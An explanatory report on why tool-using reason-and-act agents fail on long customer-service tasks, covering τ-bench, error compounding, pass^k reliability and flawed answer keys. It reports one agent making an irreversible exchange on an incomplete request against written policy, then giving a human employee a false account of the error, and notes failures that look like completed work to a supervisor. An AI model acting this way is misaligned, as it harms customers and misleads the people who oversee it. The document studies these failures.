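# Why reason-and-act agents fail on long multi-turn tasks: written policies, vague requests and error recovery

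## What a reason-and-act agent is and how it is tested

A reason-and-act agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. On each pass, the model reasons in text, calls a software tool or writes to a user, and then reads the result or reply. The name comes from ReAct, a prompting method that researchers at Princeton University and Google published in 2022. Companies now use these agents to answer customers, change bookings, search the web and write code.

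Long tasks are the hardest for these agents. Sorting out an order or a flight can take a dozen steps or more, many of which depend on earlier ones, so a wrong action near the start can spoil the rest. Much of the research on these failures is about agents that break written rules, act on a vague or incomplete request as if it were clear, or fail to notice or repair their own mistakes.

### The loop

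Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, began with a standard description of an agent. At time t the agent receives an observation o_t from its environment and takes an action a_t. It chooses the action on the basis of its context c_t, which is the whole history so far:

c_t = (o_1, a_1, …, o_(t−1), a_(t−1), o_t)

Choosing the right next action from that history can take a lot of reasoning, and an agent that can only output actions has nowhere to do it. In one of their examples, an agent in a text-based household game failed to recognize that a sink held no pepper shaker and kept issuing actions that made no sense.

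ReAct addresses this by enlarging the set of things the agent may do. If A is the set of actions available in the environment and L is the set of all possible pieces of text, a ReAct agent can choose from either set, written A ∪ L. A choice from L, called a "thought", does not affect the environment, so it returns no observation. It is only added to the context, which becomes c_(t+1) = (c_t, thought). The model reads this whole context before its next choice, so a thought can help or harm only by influencing later choices.

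One worked example the researchers wrote for their prompts shows the pattern. The agent is asked for the elevation range of the area that the eastern sector of the Colorado orogeny, an episode of mountain building, extends into. In its first thought, the agent plans to look up the orogeny, find the area and then find its elevation range. It searches for the orogeny, looks for "eastern sector" on the page and learns that the area is the High Plains. A search for "High Plains" returns two regions, so the agent searches again for the American one, reads the figures and answers. In other thoughts from these examples, the agent picks the useful line out of a long page, notes which part of a job is complete, or changes the plan after a search fails.

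The main results required no training. The researchers gave PaLM-540B, a large Google model of the time, one to six such examples and let it continue the pattern. When answering questions, the model alternated strictly between thoughts and actions. In tasks with long runs of actions, it chose which steps needed a thought.

The researchers tested ReAct on four kinds of task: questions that need two or more Wikipedia passages (HotpotQA), claims to check against Wikipedia (FEVER), household chores in a text game (ALFWorld) and shopping from a catalogue of 1.18 million products (WebShop). On the last two, ReAct did much better than an agent that acted without reasoning. The best ReAct prompt completed 71% of the ALFWorld games, against 45% for the acting-only agent, and ReAct succeeded in 40% of WebShop cases, against 30%. On HotpotQA the difference was small, 27.4% against 25.7%, and reasoning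 without actions did slightly better than both. These figures are for a 2022 model. The researchers also noticed that ReAct repeated the same thoughts and actions in some runs.

The omissions from the four tasks matter more for this report. The agent received all its instructions at the start and had nobody to ask for help. It had a goal but no written policy forbidding certain ways of reaching it. It also could not do lasting damage, because the Wikipedia tool only retrieved text and WebShop purchases were simulated. The researchers chose these restrictions to limit risk. A bad search wasted a step or two. An agent handling customer service for an airline, by contrast, deals with a live customer, has a written policy to follow and can cancel tickets.

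### The same loop, trained into the model

In 2022 the loop was a text format in which the model wrote a line beginning "Thought" and a line beginning "Action", and a program had to extract the action from the text. In June 2023 OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023) introduced a more reliable method. A developer describes the available functions in a structured format, and a model fine-tuned for the purpose detects when a function is needed and outputs a structured object with the arguments. The developer's code then runs the function and returns the result. The software developer Simon Willison, in the blog post *OpenAI* (2023), called this "effectively an implementation of the ReAct pattern" with models trained to execute it. OpenAI also advised developers to ask for the user's confirmation before any action with real-world impact, such as sending an email or making a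 purchase. ReAct's test tasks had not required this precaution.

Models were first trained on the action half of the loop, through function calling, and later on the thought half. OpenAI (2025) used reinforcement learning, which trains a model through rewards, to teach its o3 and o4-mini models (since retired from ChatGPT) how to use tools and to reason about when to use them. As of late 2026, this is ordinary behaviour. According to *Thinking*, in Anthropic's developer documentation, recent Claude models have thinking on by default and can think again after each tool result.

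Anthropic's *Thinking in tool and multi-turn workflows* uses a small example to show the effect of thinking between tool calls. A user asks for the revenue from 150 units at $50 each and how it compares with the monthly average. A model that thinks only at the start calls a calculator, then a database, then answers, with no reasoning between these steps. A model that thinks between calls gets $7,500 from the calculator, reasons that it now needs the average, gets $5,200 from the database and works out the difference before it replies. The second model follows ReAct's sequence of thought, action and observation, differing only in format.

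Two changes since 2022 affect how failures can be studied. Yao, Zhao and colleagues presented readable thoughts as an advantage because a person could inspect the reasoning and even edit it mid-task. Anthropic's interface now returns at most a summary of thinking, so an outside investigator must rely mainly on the model's actions and messages. Newer Claude models also keep thinking from earlier in the conversation in context. Older ones drop it when the user next writes, so the formula above holds for them only until that message.

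The ReAct label is still used despite these changes. *Natural Language Actor-Critic* (2025) describes ReAct prompting as the common way to build language-model agents. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) uses "ReAct loop" for a coding agent that can think in a separate phase, in which the model is given the conversation but no tools. The phase is separate because models with tools available tend to act quickly instead of thinking deeply.

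"ReAct-style" covers any language model that runs in a loop of thought, action and observation and appends each step to one growing context. It includes function-calling agents, even those that print no thoughts between calls. A step is one pass of the loop, either a tool call or a message to the user. A turn runs from a user's message to the agent's reply and may contain many steps. The trajectory is the full record of one attempt: messages, tool calls, results and any thoughts. A long-horizon task needs many dependent steps before anyone can judge whether it has succeeded.

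### τ-bench: a customer, a rule book and a database

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) at Sierra, a company that sells customer-service agents, designed *τ-bench* to test agents under conditions that the earlier tasks lacked. The name stands for tool-agent-user interaction. The benchmark has 115 tasks in a retail domain and 50 in an airline domain.

Each domain has a database. The retail one holds 500 customers, 50 types of product and 1,000 orders. The agent can access the database only through tools, and the customer has no direct access to it. Six of the 15 retail tools are read actions, which look up information such as an order or a product's variants. Seven are write actions, which change a record, for instance by cancelling an order, exchanging items or changing an address. The other two are a calculator and a transfer to a human employee.

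The agent's standing instructions also include a policy, the written rules it must follow. (In reinforcement learning papers, "policy" means the function by which a model picks its actions.) A retail agent must first identify the customer by email address, or by name and postal code. Before any write action, it must list the details and get an explicit yes. It may hand the customer to a human only when its own tools cannot handle the request. The program code enforces some rules and leaves others to the agent. For example, using a payment method that is not in the customer's profile produces an error message. But the airline's conditions for cancelling a ticket exist only in the written policy, so if the agent tries to cancel a ticket that does not qualify, the cancellation goes through.

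A second language model plays the customer. This user simulator, GPT-4 in the original experiments, follows a hidden script that gives the customer's name, goal, preferences and often temperament. It sees the conversation but not the agent's tool calls, and it ends the conversation when it judges that the request has been dealt with. Its wording varies from run to run, so researchers can give an agent the same task k times and measure how often all k attempts succeed. They call this measure pass^k.

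The ICLR version of *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2025) describes each task as a partially observable Markov decision process. Each action changes the state of the world, but the agent never sees that state, only the observations its actions bring back. Here the state consists of the database and the customer, the actions are tool calls and messages, and the observations are tool results and replies. The same call on the same records always has the same outcome, but the customer can respond differently to the same message. The policy describes only part of how this world works, so the agent has to find out the rest by looking things up and asking.

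Because the customer is part of the state in τ-bench, a message from the agent changes the state by changing what the customer knows. It may also bring out a consent or a new request on which the next write action depends. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), a survey, divides an agent's output into text, which leaves the external state alone, and tool actions, which either fetch information or modify something. That division suits private thoughts, but not messages to the customer. If the agent fails to ask the customer a question, its observations lack the information the answer would have provided.

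Scoring depends only on the final database and the agent's messages. The reward is r = r_action × r_output, where each factor is 0 or 1. r_action is 1 if the final database is identical to the one in the answer key, and r_output is 1 if the agent's messages contain every required piece of information. For example, one scripted customer, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair. If only the return or the exchange is possible, she prefers whichever saves her more, and she wants to hear both amounts. The agent passes if its only write action is the return of the bottle and its messages include the figures 54.04 and 41.64.

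This scoring works only if each task has one correct outcome. To check for that, the researchers revised the scripts after trial runs, ran each retail task more than 40 times with a GPT-4 Turbo agent, and examined tasks with few or no successes for ambiguities. The scoring is quick and needs no human judge, but its designers acknowledged that it has gaps. For example, an agent that returns the bottle without first asking for confirmation breaks the policy but still gets full marks. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) identified another gap. When the agent should refuse a request, the correct final database is the unchanged one, so an agent that does nothing at all passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. Because this affects airline scores much more than retail scores, airline scores from the original benchmark are much weaker evidence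 of rule-following than they appear.

Sierra has since extended the benchmark with τ²-bench in June 2025 and τ³-bench in March 2026, according to Victor Barres, one of the developers. The latest version adds tasks that require searching for knowledge and others conducted by voice. Sierra also incorporated a broad set of corrections to the original airline and retail tasks, so scores from before and after the corrections are not strictly comparable.

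### One order, two exchanges

The first retail task in the 2024 paper shows how much one step can affect the outcome. The agent was GPT-4o with function calling, not a text-format ReAct agent, and the transcript contains only messages, function calls and results, with no thoughts between steps. This single example does not show how often a current model would make a mistake on the same order.

The simulated customer, Yusuf Rossi, has received an order of five items. According to his hidden script, he wants to exchange the mechanical keyboard for one with clicky switches and the smart thermostat for one that works with Google Home. If no full-size clicky keyboard with coloured backlighting is available, he will take one without a backlight. He is detail-oriented and wants everything dealt with in one go. The only write action in the answer key is a call to the exchange tool that lists both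 items.

Rossi opens by giving his order number and asking about "a couple of exchanges". The agent asks for his email address (step 1). He would rather not give it and offers his name and postal code instead, which the agent uses to find his account (step 2). It then asks which items he wants to exchange and for what (step 3). He replies, "Starting with the mechanical keyboard", and describes the one he wants. The agent looks up the order (step 4) and the keyboards (step 5). The exact model exists but is out of stock, so the agent offers two alternatives (step 6). Rossi chooses the one without a backlight. The agent sets out the details and asks him to confirm (step 7), and he says yes.

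At step 8 the agent calls the exchange tool for the keyboard only. The call succeeds, and the database now shows one exchanged item, a refund of $3.17, and a change in the order's status from "delivered" to "exchange requested". At step 9 the agent reports the result and asks whether there is anything else.

The agent finds a suitable thermostat (step 10), presents it (step 11), asks for confirmation (step 12) and calls the exchange tool a second time (step 13). The tool returns the error "non-delivered order cannot be exchanged", and the agent transfers Rossi to a human (step 14). The trajectory takes eight turns and 14 steps, well under the benchmark's limit of 30.

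At step 8, the agent broke the retail policy by calling the exchange tool without first collecting all the items into a list and reminding the customer to confirm that the list was complete. The policy allows only one call to this tool, and the tool's description, which was also in the agent's context, repeats that limit. The call did name the right keyboard, replacement and credit card, and the agent had followed the rule to get the customer's agreement first.

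The request was also incomplete when the agent acted on it. Rossi had said "a couple" and "starting with", which indicated a second item he had not yet named. The simulated customer never told the agent that Rossi wanted everything done in one go. Rossi's agreement does not excuse the call either. As Yao, Shinn and colleagues point out, he authorised the exchange without knowing that the agent could issue only one, and real customers cannot be expected to know such rules. He had agreed to exchange the keyboard, but nobody had asked whether he would give up exchanging the thermostat to do so.

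The call could not be undone. The exchange tool requires the order's status to be "delivered", but step 8 had changed that status and no other tool could restore it. A return also requires a delivered order, cancellations and modifications require a pending one, and the remaining write tool changes only the address in the customer's profile. After step 8, the agent could no longer produce the correct final database, so the reward was certain to be 0 whatever it did in the next six steps. Up to step 7, asking one question would have saved the task. The code in effect enforced the once-only rule, but only by blocking a second call. The first call, which did the damage, passed every check and returned no error.

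By then the agent was right to transfer the case to a human employee, since it had no tool left that could help, but its note gave the employee a false account of what had gone wrong. The agent wrote that the system considered the order undelivered although its status was "delivered". The order did have that status at step 4, but the result of step 8, already in the agent's context, showed a new status, which explained the error.

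## Reliability over many steps and repeated attempts

In Yusuf Rossi's case, one wrong call at step 8 ruined an attempt that had gone well until then. Longer tasks leave more room for such a mistake, so success tends to fall as tasks get longer. Success also falls when an agent must get the same task right every time, even if the task is short. Both effects come from multiplying probabilities, so they are easy to confuse, but an agent can have either problem alone. It may pass every short task and fail every long one, which is a problem only with length, or it may pass a three-step task on two attempts out of three, which is a problem only with repetition.

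### How errors add up within one task

Suppose a task takes n steps, each step succeeds with probability p regardless of how the others went, and any mistake fails the task. The first two steps both succeed with probability p × p, the first three with probability p³, and the whole task with probability

success = p^n

With p = 0.99 and n = 100, the probability of completing the task is 0.99^100, or about 0.37, so an agent that gets 99% of steps right would still fail almost two-thirds of its 100-step tasks.

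*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) rearranges the formula to find the longest task an agent can complete with a given success rate s. This is roughly ln(s)/ln(p) steps, where p is the accuracy per step. For a success rate of 50%, an agent with p = 0.99 can manage about 69 steps and one with p = 0.999 about 693. Once p is close to 1, a small increase in it lets the agent complete much longer tasks.

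In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2025) applied the same reasoning to working time. He proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a human would need for the task. Each agent would then have a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and doubling the length of a task would square the chance of success. An agent that completes 50% of one-hour tasks would complete 25% of two-hour tasks. To succeed 90% of the time, an agent would have to stick to tasks about a seventh as long as its half-life. For 99%, they would have to be about a seventieth as long.

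So far every mistake has been final. Now let r be the share of mistakes that the agent repairs in time. A step spoils the task only if it goes wrong, with probability 1 − p, and the mistake stays unrepaired, with probability 1 − r. The loss per step is therefore (1 − p)(1 − r), and

success = [1 − (1 − p)(1 − r)]^n

If an agent gets each step right with probability p = 0.99 and recovers from a mistake with probability r = 0.8, recovery lowers the chance that a step makes the task fail from 0.01 to 0.002. Success over 100 steps rises from 0.37 to about 0.82, although the agent still makes one mistake per hundred steps on average. Ord thought that a constant failure rate, if it held, would suggest that the agents of the time were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

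Using the same r for every step overstates the chance of success, because some actions cannot be undone. For Rossi's exchange, r was 0. If 5 of the 100 steps are irreversible write actions and the other 95 keep r = 0.8, the chance of success is 0.99^5 × 0.998^95, or about 0.79, down from 0.82. Those five steps carry about a fifth of the total risk.

### Where the formula fails

The formula holds only if p stays the same throughout a task and across tasks of different lengths. Sinha and colleagues tested the first condition with an exercise that required no planning. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfectly accurate on the first turn. Yet Qwen3-32B, the best model in this test, fell below 50% within 15 turns, which would have taken about 69 turns at a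 constant accuracy of 99%. Accuracy per turn fell over the exercise, partly because errors already in the context led to more errors. The models in this test answered without thinking first, and models trained to think lasted much longer.

The second condition can fail before the agent has made any mistake. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with two open reasoning models. They compared accuracy on the same opening steps when these were the whole task and when they were the first half of a task twice as long. Accuracy on the shared steps was always lower in the longer task. For both models, the largest part of the effect came from the longer lists of data in the prompt. The tasks were artificial, but an agent with a long rule book and a full customer record also starts with a lot of material in its context.

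When some tasks are riskier than others, an agent's average risk of failure per step can appear to fall as tasks get longer, even if the risk within each task is constant. Suppose half of all tasks carry a 1% risk per step and the other half 10%. Average success is then 63% at 10 steps, 47% at 20 and 34% at 40. A single constant risk that gave 63% at 10 steps would give 39% at 20 and 15% at 40. The average falls more slowly because the successes increasingly come from the easy half, which accounts for almost all of them at 40 steps.

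In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), Kwa and colleagues at the research organisation METR found that the tasks models could complete 80% of the time were 4 to 6 times shorter than those they could complete 50% of the time. The half-life model, which assumes a constant risk of failure, predicts a factor of about 3. Success therefore drops faster at first and more slowly later than the model predicts, and Ord concluded in 2026 that agents' failure rates probably decline during a task. Zhao proved that such a curve cannot show whether they do, because a mixture of tasks with constant risks can also produce it, and so can tasks in which the risk rises. Ord's 2025 paper had raised the possibility of mixed difficulty in a footnote.

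The clearest measurements of how task length affects customer-service agents come from τ²-bench (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025). In its phone-support tasks, the customer has to do part of the work. For example, the agent might have to talk a simulated customer through turning off airplane mode. The success rates of GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, two OpenAI models of the time, fell as the number of required actions rose and were close to zero above seven actions.

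In another test, the agent had all the customer's tools and there was no customer. This raised success rates by 30 to 40 percentage points on shorter tasks, but by less than 20 on longer ones. Guiding a person was thus a large part of the difficulty, though long tasks remained hard without it. The tasks with more actions also involved different types of fault. Faults with picture messages took 6.0 actions on average, compared with 2.3 for a phone with no service, and often required the agent to fix an underlying service fault first. The fall in success rates towards zero therefore reflects both length and difficulty, so it cannot be used to estimate p.

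### The same task, every time

Repetition needs its own measure. Suppose an agent attempts a task n times and succeeds c times. Yao and colleagues estimate pass^k, the chance that k attempts at the task all succeed, as the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain only successes:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The benchmark's score is the average over all tasks. If an agent succeeds in 4 of 5 attempts at a task, 6 of the 10 possible pairs of attempts include only successes, so pass^2 for that task is 6/10 = 0.6.

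The older measure pass@k, common in tests of code generation, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Its estimate is 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k). In the same example, no pair of attempts consists of two failures, so pass@2 is 1. The two measures are equal at k = 1, but as k grows, pass@k rises and pass^k falls. Pass@k is useful to a programmer who can run tests on ten candidate programs and keep the one that works, but an airline needs pass^k because its agent deals with each customer once.

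In the original τ-bench experiments of 2024, GPT-4o completed 61.2% of retail tasks on a single attempt, but its pass^8, the chance of succeeding on all eight attempts at a task, was below 25%. This was still much higher than the roughly 2% expected if each attempt at every task had an independent 61.2% chance of success, so GPT-4o must have been much more reliable on some tasks than on others.

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) shows this in detail with a newer and larger benchmark, Thinkingbox, which has 507 tasks from retail, hotel booking, car insurance and two internal support desks. The set-up is like that of τ-bench, and scoring again depends on the final database, though 30 tasks also include a check on the agent's last message. Each of 18 models attempted every task 20 times. The simulated customer's wording varied, so pass^20 also measures how well an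 agent copes with different phrasings of the same request.

| Model | One attempt (pass^1) | All 20 attempts (pass^20) | Tasks always solved | Tasks never solved | Tasks with mixed results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.50% | 47.53% | 241 | 106 | 160 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.36% | 30.62% | 128 | 45 | 334 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.31% | 46.89% | 231 | 147 | 129 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.37% | 17.60% | 68 | 31 | 408 |
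| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.70% | 10.93% | 38 | 54 | 415 |

The success rates of GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 on a single attempt differ by less than one percentage point, but GPT-6 Astra's pass^20, the chance that it succeeds on all 20 attempts at a task, is more than twice as high. Average success is therefore a poor guide to how reliably an agent will succeed on repeated attempts.

The difference comes from how each model's failures are spread across tasks. If Claude Opus 5 had a 66.5% chance of solving each of the 507 tasks on any attempt, its pass^20 would be 0.665^20, or about 0.03%. If it always solved 66.5% of the tasks and never solved the rest, its pass^20 would be 66.5%. Its actual pass^20 is 47.53%, much closer to the second case. The 106 tasks that Claude Opus 5 never solved account for about 62% of its failed attempts, while the 31 that Kimi-K3 never solved account for only about 14% of its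 failed attempts.

A company can test Claude Opus 5 before deployment to find many of the kinds of task that the model consistently fails, then assign those to human staff. Testing helps less with Kimi-K3, because most of its failures are on tasks it sometimes does correctly.

Claude Opus 5 failed 106 tasks on every attempt. Faulty tasks could account for some of these failures, but not most. Kimi-K3 solved all but 31 tasks at least once, so it must have solved at least 75 of the 106.

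The published pass^20 figures need one correction before close comparison. With 20 attempts and k = 20, the estimator of Yao and colleagues counts only tasks solved on every attempt. Li and colleagues instead report (c/n)^k, so a task solved 19 times out of 20 still contributes 0.95^20, or about 0.36. They chose it because the stricter estimator scores every task with fewer than k successes as zero and so separates models poorly on hard tasks. However, the published figure for Claude Opus 5 matches the strict count exactly, since 241/507 is 47.53%. On the same count, GPT-6 Astra would score 45.6% and Kimi-K3 13.4%, which makes the gap between Claude Opus 5 and Kimi-K3 slightly larger than in the published figures.

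Repeated attempts at METR's tasks cluster in a similar way. According to Zhao, 83% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data either all succeeded or all failed, whereas about 60% would have done so if the runs had been independent.

Such data also allow a direct comparison of length with repetition. If each task had its own constant risk per step, four successes in a row at n steps would be as hard as one success at 4n steps, because (p^n)^4 = p^(4n). Zhao cites an analysis in which requiring four successes shortened the tasks that models could complete half the time by a factor of about 2.3, rather than the 4 that constant risk would predict. Extra length therefore reduced success more than extra repetition did. Either the risk rises during an attempt or longer tasks are harder from the first step, and one cannot tell which from records of final outcomes alone.

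### Has reliability improved?

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University (2026) argue that the reliability of AI agents has improved far less than their accuracy. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Their overall reliability score combines how consistent an agent is between runs, how well it copes with tool faults and reworded instructions, and how well its stated confidence predicts success. Over two years, accuracy improved greatly but this score improved only slightly.

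Part of the reason is the researchers' definition of consistency, which is (2p̂ − 1)² for a task with success rate p̂. This equals 1 (the highest possible score) if the agent always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 if it succeeds four times in five, and 0 if it succeeds half the time.

Princeton's results pages cover 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, excluding tasks with known errors. Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, has an accuracy of 20.5% and a consistency of 0.761. GPT-5.2 has 60.3% and 0.795, and GPT-5.5 has 79.5% and 0.829. Accuracy nearly quadrupled from the oldest of these models to the newest, while consistency rose only slightly.

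The same figures give an estimate of pass^2, the chance of succeeding twice in a row on a task. Multiplying out the square gives 4p̂² − 4p̂ + 1 for each task, so the average of p̂² over all tasks is (consistency + 4 × accuracy − 1)/4. The estimate is about 15% for Claude 3 Haiku, 55% for GPT-5.2 and 75% for GPT-5.5, so pass^2 rose about as much as accuracy did. However, the sample is so small that a change in one task's results can shift consistency by almost 0.04, more than the gap between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5.

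The evidence that reliability lags behind accuracy is stronger on GAIA, the study's other benchmark, a set of open-ended research tasks with web pages and files. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate on it than their predecessors but no more reliable, according to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. Many models also coped well with deliberately introduced tool faults but did worse when the instructions were merely reworded. Rabanser and colleagues used only one agent program per benchmark, so a different program around the same model could give different results.

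### Failures that look like successes

Low repeatability would matter less if a business could spot each failed attempt and run it again. Kimi-K3, for example, solved 93.89% of the Thinkingbox tasks at least once in 20 attempts, more than any other model in the test.

Li and colleagues examined 79,853 failed attempts by 12 models for outward signs of trouble. In 84.86% of them, the agent ended the conversation normally, with a final message that asked no question. In 80.88%, it had also called at least one write tool. In 67.24%, it had done both and its last tool result contained no explicit error. A supervisor who saw only the final message and the list of tool calls would have mistaken most of these failures for completed work.

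Databases from 77.61% of the failed attempts contained wrong values when compared with the correct ones, and 43.30% had unwanted extra changes. Such changes also make a second attempt harder in live service than in the benchmark. Each of the 20 attempts in Thinkingbox began with a fresh copy of the database, whereas a second attempt in live service has to start from whatever the first one left behind.

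## What counts as the agent's failure and where it begins

The failure rates so far count failures by outcome, meaning attempts that left the database in the wrong state or omitted required information. An agent fails by process when it takes a wrong step, whatever the result. It can do this and still pass if it repairs the mistake or if the scoring does not check the rule it broke. It can also fail by outcome without doing anything wrong, because the simulated customer asked for the wrong thing or the answer key is mistaken.

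Judging the process requires a rule for what makes a step wrong. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) set three conditions in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*. The agent must commit to a decision at that step, so just reading a file does not count. The decision must be wrong on the evidence the agent had at the time. It must also lead away from any path that could still solve the task. Taken literally, this last condition would rule out recovery, but the researchers also count runs in which a later step makes up for an error. It makes more sense to read the condition as requiring that the agent has left the right path for the moment. The condition about evidence matters most in customer service. By this standard, an agent that acts on a customer's false statement has made no error if it had no way to check the statement, even if the attempt fails.

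### Errors by the simulated customer

Barres and colleagues checked how often the simulated customer makes errors in τ²-bench, using conversations in which GPT-4.1 played both the customer and the agent. Two annotators checked each conversation for whether the customer followed its script and general guidelines, used its tools correctly and continued the conversation naturally. An error counted as critical if it made the task impossible, for example because the customer asked for something that contradicted its own goal.

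| Domain | Conversations checked | Critical errors | Harmless errors | GPT-4.1 agent's success on one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 100 | 13% | 34% | 56% |
| Retail | 50 | 12% | 28% | 74% |
| Telecom | 50 | 6% | 10% | 34% |

In total, the customer made errors in 47% of airline conversations, 40% of retail ones and 16% of telecom ones. The telecom customer has a simulated phone and can check its status bar or turn off airplane mode, so the customer's answers depend on what the phone shows. The airline and retail customers have only a written script to follow.

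Most of these errors did no harm, but the critical ones are a large share of all failures when the agent is good. The GPT-4.1 agent failed 26% of its retail attempts. If the simulated customer made critical errors in 12% of all retail attempts, those errors could account for almost half of the failures. The same calculation gives about 30% for airline and 9% for telecom. These are upper estimates, since the agent might have failed some of the same conversations anyway, and they come from small samples.

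Requiring an agent to pass every repeated attempt makes the problem worse. If the customer made a critical error in 12% of conversations at random, a perfect agent would pass all eight attempts at a task only 36% of the time (0.88^8), and all 20 attempts only 8% of the time. Claude Opus 5 passed all 20 attempts on almost half of the Thinkingbox tasks, so critical errors there must be rarer or concentrated in certain tasks. On the older benchmarks, customer errors could explain part of the fall in pass^k as k increases.

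### Errors in the answer key

The original airline tasks had a more serious fault. Mishra, Saeidi and colleagues (2025), in *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy*, reviewed τ-bench by hand and recalculated the scores without tasks with wrong answer keys or faulty user instructions. The published averages imply that they removed 19 of the 50 airline tasks, 16 of them for wrong keys, but only 10 of the 115 retail tasks. The agents ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model.

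| Agent | Domain | pass^1, all tasks | pass^1, cleaned | pass^5, all tasks | pass^5, cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calling | Airline | 42.4% | 60.0% | 20.0% | 32.3% |
| Function calling | Retail | 60.5% | 63.8% | 26.1% | 28.6% |
| ReAct in text format | Airline | 39.6% | 52.3% | 18.0% | 29.0% |
| ReAct in text format | Retail | 51.8% | 55.6% | 22.6% | 24.8% |

By these figures, the removed tasks accounted for 82 of the function-calling agent's 144 failed airline attempts, or 57%, but only about 16% of its failed retail attempts. Some of these attempts would have failed even with a correct key, but a study of the agent's mistakes that included them would have been badly misleading.

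Cleaning the tasks undermines the popular conclusion that airline tasks are much harder than retail tasks. The function-calling agent's gap between the two domains was 18 percentage points on the original tasks but is less than 4 on the cleaned ones, where its pass^5 is slightly higher in the airline domain. Function calling still outperforms the text format in both domains, and both agents still succeed on all five attempts far less often than on one.

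Newer models show the same pattern. Princeton's *Benchmark* page for the cleaned airline set lists faults in the 24 excluded tasks, including wrong passenger details in the answer key, ambiguous descriptions, travel dates already in the past, and answer keys that require the agent to cancel flights the policy forbids it to cancel. An agent can pass tasks with that last fault only by breaking the policy. The best of 13 agents scored 83.1% on the cleaned set, while the best score Princeton recorded on all 50 tasks was 58.8%.

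The scores for how consistently an agent's attempts at a task end the same way changed much less. They ranged from 0.31 to 0.77 on the cleaned set and from 0.38 to 0.72 on the full set. Faulty tasks can make an agent look more consistent, because it fails an impossible task every time. These agents are therefore inconsistent even though a large part of their apparent inaccuracy came from the benchmark.

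Sierra corrected wrong expected actions and ambiguities for τ³-bench, drawing largely on an audit by Amazon, but the corrected tasks may still have problems. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Koren, Bar-Haim and Goldsteen, 2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 to rate how well the expected behaviour in each airline task fitted the task description and the policy. The average ratings were between 3.5 and 5.3 out of 10. However, τ³-bench usually specifies only the final outcome and omits the steps the policy requires, which alone could lower the ratings. The low ratings are therefore a reason to check the tasks again, but they don't prove that the answer keys are wrong.

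Models are also poor at noticing such defects without prompting. Raj, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem*, had Claude Opus 4.8 examine 50 failed runs from a mixture of benchmarks, with access to the test results and files as well as the agent's actions. On its first reading it found 5% of the benchmark defects. After three requests to keep looking for evidence it had not read, it had found 50%, with no false alarms.

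### Sorting failures by effect and by cause

Once the agent is known to be at fault, its failures can be classified by what it did wrong. Yao and colleagues sorted 36 failed GPT-4o retail runs from 2024 by their effect. In 20 runs (55%) the agent used a wrong argument in a tool call or gave the customer wrong information, in 9 (25%) it made a wrong decision, and in 7 (19%) it dealt with only part of the request. With so few runs, these figures give only a rough order of frequency for one old model.

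Such a classification shows what to look for in a finished record, but the same effect can have many causes. An agent may send the wrong item number because it misread a tool result, forgot the customer's preference or never asked for it, and each of these needs a different remedy. Mishra and colleagues therefore tried to sort by cause. They reviewed up to five runs per task and described four classes:

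- **User instruction hallucination:** the simulated customer departs from its script, typically late in the conversation.
- **Agent hallucination:** the agent gives a wrong or incomplete response, for instance by overlooking an item or changing the wrong order.
- **Domain policy violation:** the agent acts against a written rule.
- **Contextual misinterpretation:** the agent mistakes the intent. A customer who wants to send an item back and receive a different one needs an exchange, but the agent processes a return.

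The researchers attribute these failures to long conversations, in which models lose track of earlier requests and rules, and they built their remedy, IRMA, on this explanation. The classes do not establish it, because they overlap and "policy violation" still describes what happened without explaining why. Judged by its effect, Yusuf Rossi's failed exchange is a partial resolution. Judged by its cause, the same tool call at step 8 could be an agent hallucination, because the agent overlooked the second item, or a policy violation, because it did not collect all the items first.

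### Root mistakes and their consequences

Neither classification separates the mistake that started a failure from those that followed. Rahman and colleagues did so for 6,967 mistakes in software engineering and computer terminal tasks. Human annotators had marked the wrong steps. A language model then assigned each mistake to one of 88 categories, grouped into 10 families, and labelled it as a root mistake or a consequence of an earlier one. The researchers fixed the categories in advance, and 10 of the 88 never occurred.

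Mistakes in the agent's actions, such as invalid commands and pointless repetition, made up 45.1% of the total, and planning mistakes another 24.0%. But only 35% of the action mistakes were root mistakes, compared with 69% of reasoning mistakes, 74% of memory mistakes and 75% of mistakes about tools and the environment, such as assuming that a program is installed when it is not. A developer who worked on the most frequent mistakes first would therefore spend much of the time on symptoms. Action mistakes still matter, because 35% of them is about 1,100 root mistakes.

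The labels also show that mistakes cluster. In software engineering, a step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In terminal tasks, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. Some of this clustering may come from difficult stretches of a task, where any step is likely to go wrong, so these figures alone don't show how many mistakes were caused by earlier ones. Root mistakes fell from 58% of all mistakes in the first third of a run to 39% in the last third.

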